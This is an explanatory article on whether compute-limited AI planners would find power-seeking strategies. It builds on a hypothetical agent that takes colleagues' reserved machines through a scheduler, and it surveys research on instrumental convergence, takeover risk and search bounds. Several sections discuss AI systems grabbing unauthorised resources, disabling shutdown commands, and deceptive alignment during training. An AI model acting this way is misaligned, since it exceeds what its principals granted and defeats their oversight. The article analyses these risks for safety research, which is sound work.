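# How hard is it for an AI planner with limited compute to find power-seeking strategies?

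## What does it mean for a strategy to cost search?

An AI agent is a program that takes a series of actions to reach a goal it is given. Suppose an engineer gives an agent a weather simulation at 9 p.m. and asks for the results by midnight. At its current speed, the simulation will finish at 3 a.m. The agent can meet the deadline by rewriting the slow parts of the code, or by moving the job to computers that the engineer's colleagues have reserved, which would give it more machine time. But it can choose the second option only if that option is among those it considers.

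AI safety researchers, who study how to keep AI systems from doing harm, have worried about the second course for almost two decades. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that a system with a harmless goal can still behave harmfully, because sufficiently advanced systems of any design will show certain tendencies unless their designers counteract them. Much of the later literature is about whether an agent would benefit from power or would seek it. How much an agent must search to find a plan for getting power is a separate question, and a small example shows what there is to count.

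### Twenty-seven plans

A *planner* is any system that generates possible courses of action, evaluates them and picks one. The textbook *Foundations of Computational Agents* describes finding a course of action as finding a path through a graph. Each point in the graph is a state of the world, each arrow is an action that leads from one state to another, and a solution is a path from the starting state to a state that meets the goal.

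To keep the midnight case small, suppose the agent has time for three steps and can choose from the same three actions at each one. It can work on the code (C), work on the scheduler, the program that divides the computers among their users (S), or launch the simulation (L). Two steps on the code are enough to find and rewrite the slow part. Two steps on the scheduler are enough to open the settings and raise the agent's own allotment by reducing the colleagues' allotments.

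```
        step 1          step 2         step 3: complete plans

                      ┌─ code         CCC    CCS    CCL *
      ┌─ code ────────┼─ scheduler    CSC    CSS    CSL
      │               └─ launch       CLC    CLS    CLL
      │
      │               ┌─ code         SCC    SCS    SCL
start ┼─ scheduler ───┼─ scheduler    SSC    SSS    SSL **
      │               └─ launch       SLC    SLS    SLL
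      │
      │               ┌─ code         LCC    LCS    LCL
      └─ launch ──────┼─ scheduler    LSC    LSS    LSL
                      └─ launch       LLC    LLS    LLL

*  rewrites the code      ** takes the colleagues' machines
```

The *branching factor* is the number of actions available at each step, and the *plan length*, or depth, is the number of decisions in a plan. Both are three here, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 complete plans. CCL is the *ordinary route*, the way of doing the task that its designers intended. SSL meets the deadline by using other people's computers, and the remaining 25 plans miss it. A fourth step would bring the total to 81. Because the total grows so quickly, any cut in the branching factor or plan length can save a lot of work, as an earlier edition of the textbook notes under *Direction of Search*.

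The *search cost* of a plan is the number of candidates that a planner must examine before it reaches that plan. Say that the planner goes through the diagram row by row, from left to right, and count the plan itself as the last candidate. CCL then costs three and SSL costs fifteen. The *search budget* is the most candidates the planner can examine before it must act. With a budget of ten, this planner finds the ordinary route and never gets as far as SSL. With a budget of twenty it can find both. (It might still stop at the first plan that meets the deadline, in which case it stops at the third candidate and the size of the budget makes no difference.)

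If the same planner starts with the scheduler branch and nothing else changes, it reaches SSL sixth and CCL twelfth. With a budget of ten, it now finds SSL, which takes the colleagues' machines, and misses CCL, the plan its designers had in mind. The length of each plan hasn't changed. How much search a plan takes therefore depends on both the plan and the planner, so a claim that a strategy is "hard to find" is incomplete unless it specifies the planner.

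*Lookahead* is the number of steps into the future that a planner examines before it acts. A lookahead of three covers the whole tree. With a lookahead of one, the planner compares only the three first moves, none of which finishes a simulation in time. Opening the scheduler's settings and locating the slow part of the code both look like wasted steps unless the planner can see, or guess, what the next step makes possible.

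### Rules for guessing

Planners rarely search without guidance. A *heuristic* is a learned or built-in rule that tells the planner which options to examine first, or how good a position is, without searching to the end. *Informed (Heuristic) Search*, a section of the same textbook, uses the term more narrowly for an estimate of the minimum path cost from the current position to the goal. A driver can use the straight-line distance to the destination, and the midnight agent could use the hours of computing it has left.

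Such estimates can mislead a planner. In one of the textbook's examples, a location seems close to the goal but has no path to it. In another, a planner that always follows the most promising option circles forever among the same few points. More accurate estimates also take more computation. For example, the surest way to learn how long the rewritten simulation will take is to run it, which would take up the whole evening.

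A *learned policy* is a heuristic, acquired in training, that assigns a probability to each possible next action. The board game Go had long been difficult for computers because its search space is enormous and its positions are hard to evaluate. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) used "policy networks" to select moves and "value networks" to evaluate positions.

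Training on the work of programmers might leave the midnight agent with, to use made-up numbers, a probability of 90% for code as its first action, 8% for launch and 2% for the scheduler. If the agent draws its first action from these probabilities, it begins with the scheduler in about one *run* out of fifty, where a run is one attempt by one agent at one task. Training on the work of system administrators could easily reverse these probabilities. In the extreme case, the planner takes whatever its policy proposes first and examines nothing else. The proposed plan then has a search cost of one, however many steps it contains.

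Agents built on language models, the systems behind chatbots, do not normally write out a tree. They produce text, which may name two or three approaches before they choose one. The vocabulary still applies if we count each approach the model raises and weighs as a candidate, though the count is rougher than in the diagram, and the model may not write down all of its weighing. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) also does not require a particular mechanism. Planning of this kind is one of the conditions for the danger it describes, and a system meets that condition if it behaves closely enough like something that uses a model of the world to select actions.

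Someone must also decide, before any search begins, what counts as an action. The textbook chapter *Solving Problems by Searching* gives the example of a driver in the Romanian town of Arad who must get to Bucharest. If each action is something like turning the steering wheel by one degree, the search will probably never find a way out of the parking lot. If each action is driving from one town to the next, there are only three roads to consider from Arad, and the problem becomes manageable. But the plan then leaves out all finer detail, along with any action that someone judged irrelevant, such as turning on the radio.

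Both effects matter for the midnight agent. If its list of actions contains only edits to the code, SSL is not in the tree, and no search budget is large enough to find it. The length of SSL also depends on what counts as one step. An agent with a ready-made command for changing allotments needs one step, while an agent working through a settings page click by click might need thirty. The diagram makes SSL exactly as long as the ordinary route to keep the example simple, but the lengths may differ in real tasks.

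### Power as a means

A *power-seeking strategy* is a plan that gains resources or access beyond what the agent's principals (the people it works for) have granted, or that resists correction or shutdown, as a means to some other goal. SSL fits this definition, but a message asking the engineer for more machines does not, because the engineer can refuse. A plan that disables the engineer's command for stopping the job would fit even if it gained no machines, because it resists shutdown so that the simulation can finish.

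The clause about means is important because the midnight agent doesn't have to want computers for their own sake. It can seek them just because they help it meet its deadline. The definition also covers very small acts such as SSL, which is far less serious than the scenarios in which AI systems take control away from humanity.

*Instrumental convergence* is the thesis that the same means are useful for many different final goals. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it serves the final one. An agent that must translate a library and an agent that must design a bridge have unrelated final goals, but both would benefit from extra machine time and from staying in operation until the work is done.

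The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its best-known wording in 2012. He called certain instrumental values convergent because attaining them would raise an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". He concluded that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

### Helpful, found, chosen

The prediction that AI systems will seek power usually combines three claims. The first is that a power-seeking strategy would help the system reach its goal. The second is that the planner finds the strategy, meaning it generates and examines the plan before its compute budget runs out. The third is that the planner then chooses the strategy over the alternatives.

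*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) separates two claims, the first of which Bostrom presents as "implying" the second. *Goal Realization* is the claim that there are several values whose attainment would raise the chances of an agent achieving its final goal, for many goals and many situations. *Goal Pursuit* is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue such values. Thorstad argues that one can accept the first claim without accepting the second.

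For example, money would serve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He then describes a much stronger claim, *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*, that agents would pursue instrumental values such as money so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. He holds that the argument for an existential risk from power-seeking AI needs this strongest version, and that the argument's leading defences do not establish it. His conclusion is about these arguments and leaves open what AI systems will do.

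Thorstad thinks of bank robbery with almost no search, then rejects it, which shows a gap between a plan being useful to an agent and the agent pursuing it. The need to search creates another gap, because even an agent with no scruples may fail to pursue a useful plan if it never finds it. Bostrom's wording covers this step, if at all, with the word "intelligent", on the assumption that an intelligent agent will notice what would help it. He doesn't specify how intelligent the agent must be or how much it must search.

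Even the claim about usefulness needs qualification. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) states the claim in terms of decision theory and finds "at least an element of truth" in it. It also finds that ranking an agent's options by power sometimes requires knowing something substantive about the agent's final goals. This limits what the claim can predict, though less so for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. In the midnight case, the goal is known and the options are easy to rank, provided that the simulation can use several computers at once.

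Suppose the engineer returns at midnight to find the results ready and the colleagues' machines untouched. There are at least three possible explanations: extra machines would have been useless because the simulation runs on one computer at a time, the agent never reached SSL in its search, or it examined SSL and rejected it. The engineer cannot tell these apart from the outcome, but a larger search budget could change the agent's choice only in the second case. It would not make extra machines useful, or give an agent that had already rejected SSL a new reason to accept it. For the row-by-row planner, raising the budget from ten candidates to twenty lets it consider SSL for the first time. Whether it then chooses SSL depends on how it evaluates plans. If SSL would finish at ten o'clock and CCL at half past eleven, and the planner scores plans by finishing time alone, it will choose SSL and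 use the colleagues' machines.

Search cost measures only how hard a plan is to find. An agent that finds a plan easily may still not choose it, and the difficulty of finding a plan does not show whether it would work.

An exchange in Thorstad's paper shows how easily finding a strategy gets confused with choosing it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had imagined a superintelligent system that must cure cancer as fast as possible and gives every living human tumours to test its drugs. Thorstad asked OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer with that sole aim, and it listed a range of sensible strategies. When he then asked whether it would consider infecting all living humans with tumours, it refused and gave moral reasons.

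Thorstad uses the exchange as evidence that language models understand more than the literal wording of a badly specified goal. Russell's plan could be missing from the first list because the model rejected it or because the model never found it. Before the second answer, Thorstad supplied the plan himself, so the model didn't have to search for it and only had to choose whether to accept it. The second answer is therefore evidence about the model's choice, though thin evidence, since how a model replies in conversation may differ from how it acts with tools and a deadline.

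With a learned policy, the distinction between finding a plan and choosing it can be unclear inside the system as well. Suppose the developers penalise the midnight agent in training each time it touches the scheduler without permission. The agent might learn to give SSL a low score, so that it considers the plan and rejects it. Or the penalty might lower the probability of the scheduler action from 2% to almost zero, so that the agent rarely evaluates SSL and its way of scoring plans doesn't change. Both agents would leave the machines alone on most evenings. They would differ when a colleague mentioned the scheduler in a message, because the message would remove most of the search the second agent needs to find SSL.

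## Why might a limited planner never find a power-seeking strategy?

An engineer who finds the colleagues' machines untouched at midnight might conclude that the agent never thought of using them. Expecting the same of AI agents in general takes an argument, with four premises and a conclusion:

1. Power-seeking strategies are long. They take many more decisions than the ordinary route.
2. Search cost grows steeply with plan length.
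3. The planner's search budget is small.
4. Nothing shortens the search. For example, the planner has no heuristic that favours such strategies, and nobody gives it a hint.
5. Therefore the planner must act before it reaches a power-seeking strategy.

The number of possible plans grows quickly with their length. If SSL takes thirty clicks and the agent has three options at each click, there are about 206 trillion plans of that length. But "steeply" and "small" are vague, and the argument's conclusion follows only if every power-seeking strategy takes more search than the budget allows, since the planner needs to find just one. The budget must also be large enough to find the ordinary route, or the planner is useless. For the row-by-row planner, any budget from three to fourteen candidates is enough to find CCL but not SSL. The planner that starts with the scheduler reaches SSL before CCL,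 so any budget that lets it find CCL also lets it find SSL.

The premises come from several authors, most of whom were arguing for something else.

### Small jobs and short deadlines

Much of the case for small budgets comes from Eric Drexler, who objects to picturing advanced AI as a single agent with a will of its own. He sees AI systems as products of research and development that perform services, such as translating a book. In his talk *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2018) described these services as doing something that someone supposedly wants "in bounded time with bounded resources". Many of them, including self-driving cars, are agents, but they pursue bounded tasks with bounded goals. In a report with the same title, Drexler (2019) considered AI that could eventually perform all human tasks, and held that systems with bounded goals could provide even that full range of services.

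A time limit caps the number of candidate plans a planner can examine. It also makes some plans useless even if the planner finds them immediately, because they take too long to carry out. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task. Hacking into extra computers might help in principle, but the AI might not have time to do it.

Getting extra machines is more likely to save time on a longer job. As a made-up example, suppose the remaining work is a computation that takes *w* minutes, that extra machines would make it three times as fast, and that the agent can't start it until it has them. If getting the machines takes *t* minutes, the agent saves time only if *t* + *w*/3 is less than *w*, so *t* must be less than two thirds of *w*. In a ten-minute job, the agent would have to finish the hacking in less than seven minutes. The weather simulation takes six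 hours, so the agent would save time even if getting the machines took almost four hours, and it would meet the midnight deadline if it had them by 10 p.m.

Carlsmith expects many of the most problematic kinds of power-seeking, which aim at large amounts of resources and power, to take a decent amount of patience. A short deadline is an obstacle to these even if the planner can find them, but much less of an obstacle to SSL.

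Drexler's later work, *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025), relies even less on planners overlooking power-seeking strategies. He argued from the way developers select AI systems. Evolution selected whole organisms, so self-preservation underlies everything else an animal does. Developers instead adjust a model's internal numbers to reduce its errors on training tasks, and the model's survival is not part of that objective. He concluded that basic drives to survive and acquire resources do not emerge by default, though designers could build them in and some conditions might produce them.

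In January 2026 Drexler revised the essay and renamed it *The Resource Frame*. He accepts that the arguments from instrumental convergence are correct if their conditions hold, most importantly that a system acts on final goals rather than merely reasoning about them. He also wants systems that carry out tasks to be "bounded in authority and resources, not capability", and he thinks a smarter system is better in every role. If "resources" includes compute, this still supports giving each task a small compute budget. But a smarter system will usually achieve more with the same compute, and Drexler doesn't rely on it failing to find power-seeking strategies.

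### What more compute buys

Omohundro, who described the tendencies he calls drives in 2008, later examined how scarce compute affects them. A fully rational agent would consider every sequence of actions and everything it might observe along the way, then take the action with the best expected result. In the slides *Design Principles for Safe AGI*, Omohundro (2011) shows that the number of computational steps this requires grows exponentially with the number of time steps. He concludes that full rationality requires too much computation for real systems.

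Real systems are still not irrational at random, because something shaped them for a purpose. Evolution shapes organisms to survive, for instance, and researchers shape AI systems to behave usefully. In Omohundro's model, a fully rational shaper considers all the systems that fit within certain limits on time and memory, and picks the one that will do best by the shaper's own standard. As the limits loosen, the best choice changes:

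| Type of system | What it does before it acts |
|---|---|
| Constant action | Nothing. It always takes the same action, such as moving left in a world where the reward is always on the left. |
| Stimulus-response | Looks up a response to what it senses now. |
| Simple learning | Estimates a few unknown quantities, such as which of two levers pays more. |
| Deliberative | Builds a model of its environment and reasons about what to do. |
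| Meta-reasoning | Also models and improves parts of its own reasoning. |
| Self-improving | Can model all of its own behaviour and redesign itself completely. |
| Fully rational | Works out the action with the best expected result. |

The model also gives a reason to keep budgets small. Extra compute usually improves a system's performance less and less, so a sensible buyer stops when another unit would cost more than it adds. If the engineer cares only about the deadline, the row-by-row planner gives her everything she wants after three candidates, and she has no reason to pay for the fifteen needed to reach SSL. A more complex task or cheaper compute would justify a larger budget. The assumption of a small budget is therefore much more likely to hold for cheap, routine jobs than for AI in general.

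Omohundro holds that the drives appear before the deliberative stage, where search over plans begins, though he doesn't assign each drive to a stage. He says the drives apply to limited systems almost as strongly as to fully rational ones, and points out that even simple stimulus-response insects expertly avoid predators, although their actions are completely preprogrammed. A summary of one of his 2011 talks, on the website of his company Self-Aware Systems, makes the more cautious claim that limited systems show the drives of fully rational ones "in many regimes".

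An insect can stay alive by using a reflex produced by evolution over many generations, without having to search for a plan itself. Similarly, training may give a planner a policy that proposes a power-seeking strategy first, so the planner has to consider only one candidate. This possibility seriously undermines the premise that nothing shortens the search, which otherwise looks reasonable for a system with very little compute.

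It is less clear how far the comparison applies to AI. Avoiding predators helped nearly all of the insect's ancestors, but taking other people's machines helps an agent in training only if its training tasks allow and reward it. Omohundro's slides also include theorems that fully rational systems will resist shutdown and seek more resources, but for limited systems he offers a general argument and examples from biology.

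### A planner that doesn't know enough

Developers could try to make the no-shortcut premise true by controlling what the planner knows. Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, proposed compressing an AI system into the smallest program that can still learn well. (MDL stands for "minimum description length".) Developers would then teach each copy only what it needs for its speciality, such as theorem proving or aircraft design.

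By removing knowledge, the proposal would also remove plans that depend on it. A specific plan for acting in the outside world contains many facts that the planner can't work out by reasoning alone. Drexler compares these facts to vocabulary, since a system that has never been exposed to a language can't guess its words. The midnight agent couldn't come up with SSL without knowing, or being able to find out, that the colleagues' machines exist and that the scheduler controls them.

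Drexler would also start each task from the same stored state, so the system carries nothing over from earlier tasks. An agent that discovered the scheduler on Monday would have to discover it again on Tuesday, with a fresh compute budget. Without that rule, the small budgets for each task could add up to a large one over a year.

He acknowledges that it can be extremely hard to judge how much a system could infer from informal knowledge of the world, and that safe specialists can combine into a risky system. There is also no sharp line between planning a circuit and planning a strategy. An agent that is very good at planning within a narrow field may need only a little more information to plan well outside it.

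Most agents in use today are built the other way round, from language models that learn from enormous amounts of general text and are then adapted to particular jobs. By 2019 Drexler himself held that a system can stay focused on its task even with broad knowledge of the world. In his 2025 essay, he adds that training text contains many examples of people who value their own survival and pursue power and resources. Language models learn these patterns and can use them when something in the context evokes them.

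He may well be right that such patterns are easier to modify than a basic drive would be, but either way they weaken the premise that the planner has no shortcut. A model trained on text about people who borrowed equipment without asking doesn't need to work out the idea from the layout of a settings page.

### How far ahead is it worth looking?

Even a planner with plenty of compute may gain little from long plans. The computer scientists Barak and Edelman argue in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"* (2022) that noise and chaos limit how much planning far ahead helps. In weather forecasting, for example, a sophisticated model easily beats a simple rule for tomorrow's weather, but neither can do much better than the seasonal average for a date months away. If most human affairs are like this, an AI that is much better than people at processing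 information would have a large advantage in short tasks and a smaller one in schemes that take years. Barak and Edelman stress that they have not proved their claims and only believe them more likely to be true than false.

A planner may come across a long plan and still have no reliable way to score it. Suppose it predicts the result of each step correctly 90% of the time, and its errors are independent. It then predicts every step correctly about 73% of the time for a three-step plan, and about 4% of the time for a thirty-step plan.

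*The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza, Singh and colleagues, 2015) is a mathematical study of a planner that has to estimate from limited data how its world works. The researchers judged the planner's behaviour over a long horizon but had it plan over a shorter one by lowering the discount factor, a number below one that reduces the value of a reward for each step of delay. A factor of 0.9 corresponds to looking about ten steps ahead, and 0.99 to about a hundred.

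"The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy" proves an upper limit on how much a planner loses compared with the best possible policy. One part of this limit comes from ignoring the distant future and shrinks as the planning horizon gets longer. The other part comes from errors in the planner's model of the world and grows with the horizon, because a planner that looks further ahead chooses from a larger set of possible policies and has more chances to pick one that only looks good because the model is wrong. With little data, the planner can therefore do better with a short horizon, even when its performance is judged over a long one. The best horizon gets longer with more data, so any safety that comes from an inaccurate model will fade as the model improves.

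Both lines of argument apply best to plans whose steps must all be chosen in advance. The midnight agent could open the scheduler, see what is there and then decide what to do next, so it has a chance to correct its errors along the way. A plan with many steps can also take little time. Thirty clicks on a settings page might take two minutes, and chaos has little effect on a computer system in that time. Barak and Edelman's case is therefore much stronger against a scheme to take over the world than against SSL.

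A reply to their essay on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI safety, raises a different difficulty. Suppose that a system in training happens to have a long-term goal. Training changes systems that perform badly, so the system can protect its goal by performing well. The reply calls this mechanism *deceptive alignment* and says that a very wide range of long-term goals would lead to it. The system would be resisting correction without a long or complicated plan, because for now it would only have to do each task properly. However, it would first have to understand that it was in training and that training could change its goal.

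### Overlooked or unwanted

In the essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith treats finding a power-seeking strategy as a separate condition for danger. He calls an option *rogue* if it involves seeking or keeping power in problematic and unintended ways. In the central cases he has in mind, an AI must be able to make plans, its planning must drive its behaviour, and it must be consistent enough to carry its plans through. Its search must also include a rogue option, which requires it to know enough about the world to recognise a path to power and see what the power would be good for.

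Even an AI with all this knowledge may not consider a rogue option, and Carlsmith distinguishes two cases. In one, the AI would have rejected the option if it had considered it. Similarly, a person going out for coffee doesn't consider taking over the world to make sure they get it, and would immediately dismiss the idea if someone suggested it. In the other, the AI would have chosen the rogue option. Carlsmith compares this AI to a sociopath who feels no guilt and would happily rob an elderly neighbour, but has never thought of it.

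Limited search adds no safety in the coffee case, because the AI would reject the power-seeking plan even if it found it. It matters in the case of the sociopath, where the AI would prefer the plan and failing to consider it is a mistake by the AI's own standards. An engineer who relies on limited search for safety is relying on the AI to keep making that mistake. She needs the midnight agent to plan well enough to fix the simulation while still missing a plan it would prefer.

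If each candidate takes compute and good ideas are rare, it can be quite reasonable for a limited planner to stop after ten, even though the eleventh might have been better. Calling this a mistake may be slightly unfair, since Omohundro's rational shaper would sometimes design a system that does the same. But the planner stops because searching takes compute, so the case for stopping weakens when compute gets cheaper or the task becomes important enough to justify a longer search.

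Carlsmith expects capable planners to meet the condition by default. People want AI agents that can design an experiment or run a company, and an agent that does this well will search a wide range of creative plans and understand how resources can help it. He makes an exception for an aligned AI, which in principle might never consider rogue plans. He also thinks people can probably get much useful work from systems that lack one or more of the conditions for danger, including systems with little awareness of their situation. Dividing an agent into separate modules, much as Drexler suggests, might also help, but Carlsmith would then apply the same test to the whole agent. For example, one module might only list available machines and another only assign jobs, but the agent that uses both could still put SSL together.

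## How fast does the cost grow with the length of a plan?

For a planner with no guidance, the compute needed for search grows exponentially with the length of the plan. If *b* actions are available at each step, there are *b*ᵈ possible plans of *d* steps, so each extra step multiplies the number of plans by *b*.

Suppose the midnight agent has 20 actions at each step and only one sequence of 30 steps gets it what it needs. There are 20³⁰ sequences of that length, or about 10³⁹. A planner that examined a billion of them per second would need more than 10²² years to examine them all. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) prove that learning by trial and error can do little better in the worst case. For any algorithm that learns this way, there is some task where it must try about half of all possible sequences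 to have an even chance of finding the best one. The task in their proof rewards exactly one sequence, so a failed attempt rules out only that sequence.

Most real tasks are easier than that, partly because *b*ᵈ counts plans, and many different plans lead to the same situation. An agent that opens a settings page and closes it again is back where it started. *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees* (Orseau, Lattimore and colleagues, 2018) gives an extreme example with two actions at each step, one of which always leads back to the start. Within 30 steps, a planner that recognises repeats has about 60 points to examine instead of about a billion plans.

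Lipovetzky and Geffner, in *Width and Serialization of Classical Planning Problems*, measure a problem by its *width*, roughly the number of facts a planner must track together. They describe a blind search whose running time grows exponentially with the width rather than with the length of the plan. Many standard test problems for planners have a small width if the goal is a single fact. The goal "the agent's allotment is higher" is also a single fact, but a real computer system may be more complex than those test problems.

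### Searching in order of promise

Most of the savings come from guidance. Orseau, Lattimore and colleagues introduced an algorithm called *Levin tree search*, which uses a policy to decide what to examine next. It works as follows:

1. The planner keeps a list of points it could examine, which at first contains only the starting point.
2. It gives each point on the list a score: the number of steps needed to get there, divided by the probability that the policy gives to that whole sequence of steps.
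3. It takes the point with the lowest score and checks whether it meets the goal.
4. If not, it *expands* the point, which means adding every possible next step to the list, and goes back to step 2.

For the first action, the midnight agent's made-up policy gave probabilities of 90% to code, 8% to launch and 2% to the scheduler. Their scores are 1/0.9 ≈ 1.1, 1/0.08 = 12.5 and 1/0.02 = 50, so the planner starts with code. If the policy also gives 90% to each of the next two steps of CCL, the ordinary route, their scores are about 2.5 and 4.1. The planner therefore reaches CCL without examining the other two branches. If CCL had failed, the planner would have tried the launch branch next, and the scheduler only after examining everything with a score below 50.

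Ranking points by probability alone can fail completely. Suppose the agent is equally likely to open a log file or the settings, and that once it is in the log file, the policy always proposes the next page. If the log never ends, every page has a probability of one half, however far the agent has read, so the planner would never reach a plan in the settings branch with a probability of one quarter. Dividing the number of steps by the probability makes each new page score worse than the last, so the planner eventually leaves the log.

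The algorithm comes with a guarantee. In the version given by Orseau, Hutter and Lelis (2023), in *Levin Tree Search with Context Models*, if a target is *d* steps from the start and the policy gives the path to it a probability π, then

expansions ≤ 1 + *d*/π.

The proof starts from the target's score, *c* = *d*/π. When the planner reaches the target, every point it has examined has a score of at most *c*. If an explored branch ends at a point with probability *p*, that point is at most *c* × *p* steps deep, because otherwise its score would exceed *c*. Every examined point except the start lies on the path to some branch end, so the number of these points is at most the sum of the branch ends' depths. That sum is at most *c* times the branch ends' total probability, which can't exceed one because each point divides its own probability among the steps that follow it. So the planner has examined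 at most *c* points, plus the start.

For the plan with 20 actions and 30 steps, the policy makes an enormous difference:

| Probability of each right step | Probability of the whole plan | Expansions needed, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (no guidance) | 1 in 10³⁹ | about 3 × 10⁴⁰ |
| 0.5 | 1 in 1.1 billion | about 3 × 10¹⁰ |
| 0.9 | 1 in 24 | about 700 |
| 0.9 for 29 steps, 0.001 for one | 1 in 21,000 | about 640,000 |

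The limit in the first row is about 30 times the number of possible sequences because it counts a shared step once for every branch that uses it. With a better policy, the search still grows exponentially with the number of steps, but the base of the exponential is much smaller. If the policy gives each right step a probability of 0.5, the search is about as hard as if there were two actions at each step. At 0.9, it is about as hard as if there were 1.1. The guarantee holds wherever the policy comes from, so how to train one this good is a separate question.

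In their 2018 paper, Orseau and colleagues tested Levin tree search on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The solutions it found averaged about 40 moves, and with four possible moves at each step, there are something like 10²⁴ sequences of that length. Using a neural network trained as the policy, the search solved all 1,000 test levels with an average of about 6,600 expansions each. Without a useful policy, it solved only 88 levels within a limit of 100,000 expansions per level.

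The guarantee makes demanding assumptions. Each action must always have the same result, and the planner must know that result and be able to return to any earlier point. A planner with an accurate model of a computer system can do this. An agent clicking through a live settings page can't always undo its actions.

### One unfamiliar step

In the last row of the table, the policy is as good as in the row above except at one step, to which it assigns a very low probability. Because of that step alone, finding the plan takes 900 times as much compute as in the row above. The other 29 steps together multiply the compute by only 21.

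The Sokoban results show a similar imbalance between levels. The search needed about 2.7 million expansions for 998 of the 1,000 levels combined, and almost 4 million more for the other two. Orseau and colleagues think this is probably because the policy never solved the harder levels in training, so it learned only from the easier ones.

A bound like *d*/π is an upper limit, so it can show that a planner will find a plan but can't show that it will miss one. Anyone who wants to rely on limited search needs a lower limit. The 2023 paper by Orseau and colleagues provides one. Using *c* for the target's score again, at least

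(*c*/*D* − 1)/(*b* − 1)

points have a score no higher than the target's, where *D* is one more than the average depth of the branch ends. For a tree with two actions, 30 steps and no guidance, this gives about 1.04 billion points, while the upper limit is about 32 billion. The tree has about 2.1 billion points down to that depth, so the lower limit is the more accurate of the two.

Much of the gap arises because, when branches share their first twenty steps, the upper limit counts those steps once for each branch. *Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (Orseau, Hutter and Lelis, 2024) fixes this with a score that adds up 1/π for every point along the path, including the start, and counts shared steps only once. The true number of expansions then lies between roughly the target's score divided by the average number of actions and the score itself.

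With the new score, the upper limit for the plan whose steps all have a probability of 0.9 falls from about 700 expansions to 227. For the plan with one unfamiliar step, the limits depend on where that step comes. The planner needs between about 1,100 and 21,000 expansions if the step comes last, but between about 10,000 and 203,000 if it comes first, because the low probability then carries through the rest of the plan.

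The midnight agent has three hours. If it can examine one candidate per second, its search budget is 10,800 candidates, which is plenty for finding the plan with only familiar steps. For the plan with an unfamiliar step, the budget falls between the two limits wherever that step comes. These limits therefore don't determine whether the agent would find the plan in time, and an engineer couldn't use them to be sure that it would miss it.

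Even if developers make a step extremely improbable, a planner may still find it within a realistic compute budget by mixing a little random choice into its policy. The 2018 paper suggests this for policies that sometimes wrongly give an action almost no chance. Suppose training has reduced the probability of the unfamiliar step to one in a billion, which raises the original bound to about 640 billion. If the planner picks an action completely at random 1% of the time, every action has a probability of at least 1 in 2,000, and the bound falls to about 1.7 million. The random choices also make the familiar steps slightly less likely, but this raises the bound far less than the unfamiliar step's higher probability lowers it. In Sokoban, adding 1% of noise reduced the total from 6.6 million expansions to 5 million, although the easier levels took more expansions.

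*Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts* (Pendurkar and Sharon, 2026) applies Levin tree search to the intermediate thoughts that a language model produces while it works on a problem. The search uses the model's probability for each thought as its policy, so it doesn't need extra queries to find out which thoughts look promising. In tests with four language models on block stacking, logic and sorting problems, Levin tree search was at least as accurate as other search methods given the same fixed number of queries.

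A language model has far too many possible next thoughts to list, so the planner samples a few at each point and searches the resulting tree. Pendurkar and Sharon prove that the Levin bound still holds, but only for answers in the sampled tree. If the planner samples 20 thoughts at the point where it needs one with a probability of 0.001, it has only about a 2% chance of drawing that thought. If it doesn't draw it, the plan isn't in the tree, so searching that tree for longer won't find it, though a new run might. The bound also covers only the first finished answer the planner reaches, which may be wrong.

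### Breaking a plan into pieces

A *subgoal* is an intermediate state that a planner aims for on the way to its goal. Subgoals reduce the number of plans to search because they replace one large exponent with several small ones. With two possible actions at each step, a 100-step search covers 2¹⁰⁰ plans, or about 10³⁰. If the planner knows which state it has to reach after 50 steps, it can instead run two 50-step searches, which together cover 2 × 2⁵⁰ plans, or about 2 × 10¹⁵.

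Richard Korf analysed these savings in 1987. Craig Knoblock's *Search Reduction in Hierarchical Problem Solving* (1991) shows that a good set of subgoals can make search grow linearly, rather than exponentially, with the length of the solution. Montgomery and Durfee give the formulas in *Search Reduction in Hierarchical Distributed Problem Solving* (1993). With one level of subgoals, a planner facing a problem of *n* steps first finds a rough plan of about √*n* steps, then fills in each gap with a search of about √*n* steps. For the 30-step plan, it could find five subgoals by searching for a rough plan of five steps, then run five searches of six steps each. With 20 options at each step, it would search about 323 million candidates, down from 10³⁹.

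With more levels, the planner breaks up each gap again until every search is short. A plan of 27 steps takes 13 searches of three steps each: one for the outline, three to fill it in and nine for the details. This means checking 13 × 20³, or 104,000, candidates. A plan three times as long takes 40 such searches and 320,000 candidates, so tripling the length only about triples the work. If separate agents fill in the gaps at the same time, the 27-step plan takes only as long as three searches in a row, though the total work stays the same. Montgomery and Durfee confirmed the pattern on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another.

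That puzzle suits the method unusually well, because the pieces are of equal size and the planner never has to throw away a rough plan. Bacchus and Yang noticed that subgoals sometimes made their planners slower, and studied less favourable cases in *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving*. A rough plan may be impossible to fill in, so the planner has to go back and find another. The pieces can also interfere with each other. For instance, the midnight agent's subgoals might be to raise its allotment and to move the job. If moving the job makes the scheduler recalculate everyone's allotments, the agent has to solve both at once. Two three-step searches then become one six-step search, and the number of candidates rises from 16,000 to 64 million. If all the pieces interact, the planner again has to search *b*ᵈ candidates.

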